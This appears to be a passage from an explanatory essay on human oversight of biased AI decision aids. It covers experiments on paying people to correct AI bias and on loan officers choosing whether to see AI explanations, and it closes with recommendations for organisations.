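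People's first answers could also help an organisation detect the bias. Suppose recruiters record their own decisions before seeing the AI's, and want to accept 30% of the women it rejects but only 10% of the men it rejects. That difference gives the organisation a reason to check how the AI treats women, even if no single recruiter notices the pattern. It doesn't prove that the AI is biased, because the recruiters could be favouring women. This is worth testing with an AI whose bias the researchers know.

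### Paying people to look for bias

People may have enough time and still not want to spend it checking an AI. Rewarding them for good decisions does not necessarily change how they use its advice. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), people made bail decisions with advice from a machine. They responded more to the advice when they were paid to follow it, but not when they were paid to be right or to avoid a particular kind of error.

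Financial incentives can also work against fairness. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned more when the applicants they chose had performed well, and they followed an AI that they knew was discriminatory. Li and Fan, in *Bias in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, instead paid people to find and correct biased predictions. They based this incentive on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory that people examine a message carefully only if they are motivated and able to.

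In the first of two experiments, both using real-world data, people paid to correct bias made less biased decisions than a control group, and their predictions were just as accurate. The second experiment compared this incentive with a payment for accuracy. The advantage of paying people to correct bias was greater among those who enjoy thinking hard, who reduced the bias more.

This is some of the most direct evidence that motivation helps people correct a bias. But people who are paid to find bias also learn that there may be some, so the first experiment's result could come from that hint as much as from the money. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving all participants the same warning and paying only half of them.

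People also may not have found the AI's actual mistakes. If a bias makes an AI less accurate, correcting its mistakes should make decisions more accurate, not just keep them as accurate as before. People could have reduced the bias by accepting more members of the disadvantaged group without knowing which of them the AI had misjudged. But if the real-world outcomes reflected discrimination, a fairer decision might count as an error, and keeping accuracy steady would be more impressive.

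An organisation that copied this scheme would need to know the AI's bias to decide who had earned the bonus, and if it knew the bias, it could try to repair the AI. It might do better to reward staff for reporting suspicious patterns and have an auditor check the reports. It would also need to check what people do when the AI is fair, because people paid to find bias may "correct" decisions that were already right, much as the students corrected for a speaker's likeability when it had not influenced them.

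### Choosing not to know

In Chan's lending experiment, described in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, people avoided explanations when their bonuses depended on repayment. Participants decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get an interest-free loan. An AI had classified one as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could choose whether to see this prediction, and many could also choose whether to see an explanation of it.

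About 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% of those offered an explanation wanted it. Participants who earned more if the borrower repaid were more eager than others to see the prediction. In one version, which drew attention to checking for fairness, these participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than those whose pay did not depend on repayment.

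They were not just saving time. When Chan replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones, this difference almost disappeared.

Explanations that revealed discrimination led Chan's participants to override the AI more, whereas the gender bar in the earlier lending experiment led people to accept fewer women. Correction may have been easier in Chan's experiment because participants chose between two borrowers, so anyone who objected to the AI's reasons could pick the other borrower. People who see applicants one at a time have to work out whom to accept instead.

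The results suggest that organisations shouldn't make explanations optional for staff who profit from following the AI. Staff may still ignore an explanation that is displayed automatically, but displaying it removes the easiest way to avoid it. In his interview with Arizona State University about the Asian loan evaluators, Lu also recommends that banks set rules for when staff may override an algorithm, and regularly review how overrides affect both wrongful rejections and bad loans.

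People can also turn down useful explanations when fairness is not at stake. In a second experiment, Chan's participants considered a borrower whom the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then found out for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional qualification.

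This made the explanation more valuable, because it would show whether the AI had penalised the gap. If it had, participants would know that it had misjudged the borrower and could discount its warning. If it had not, the warning was still valid. Yet according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the amount participants were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning.
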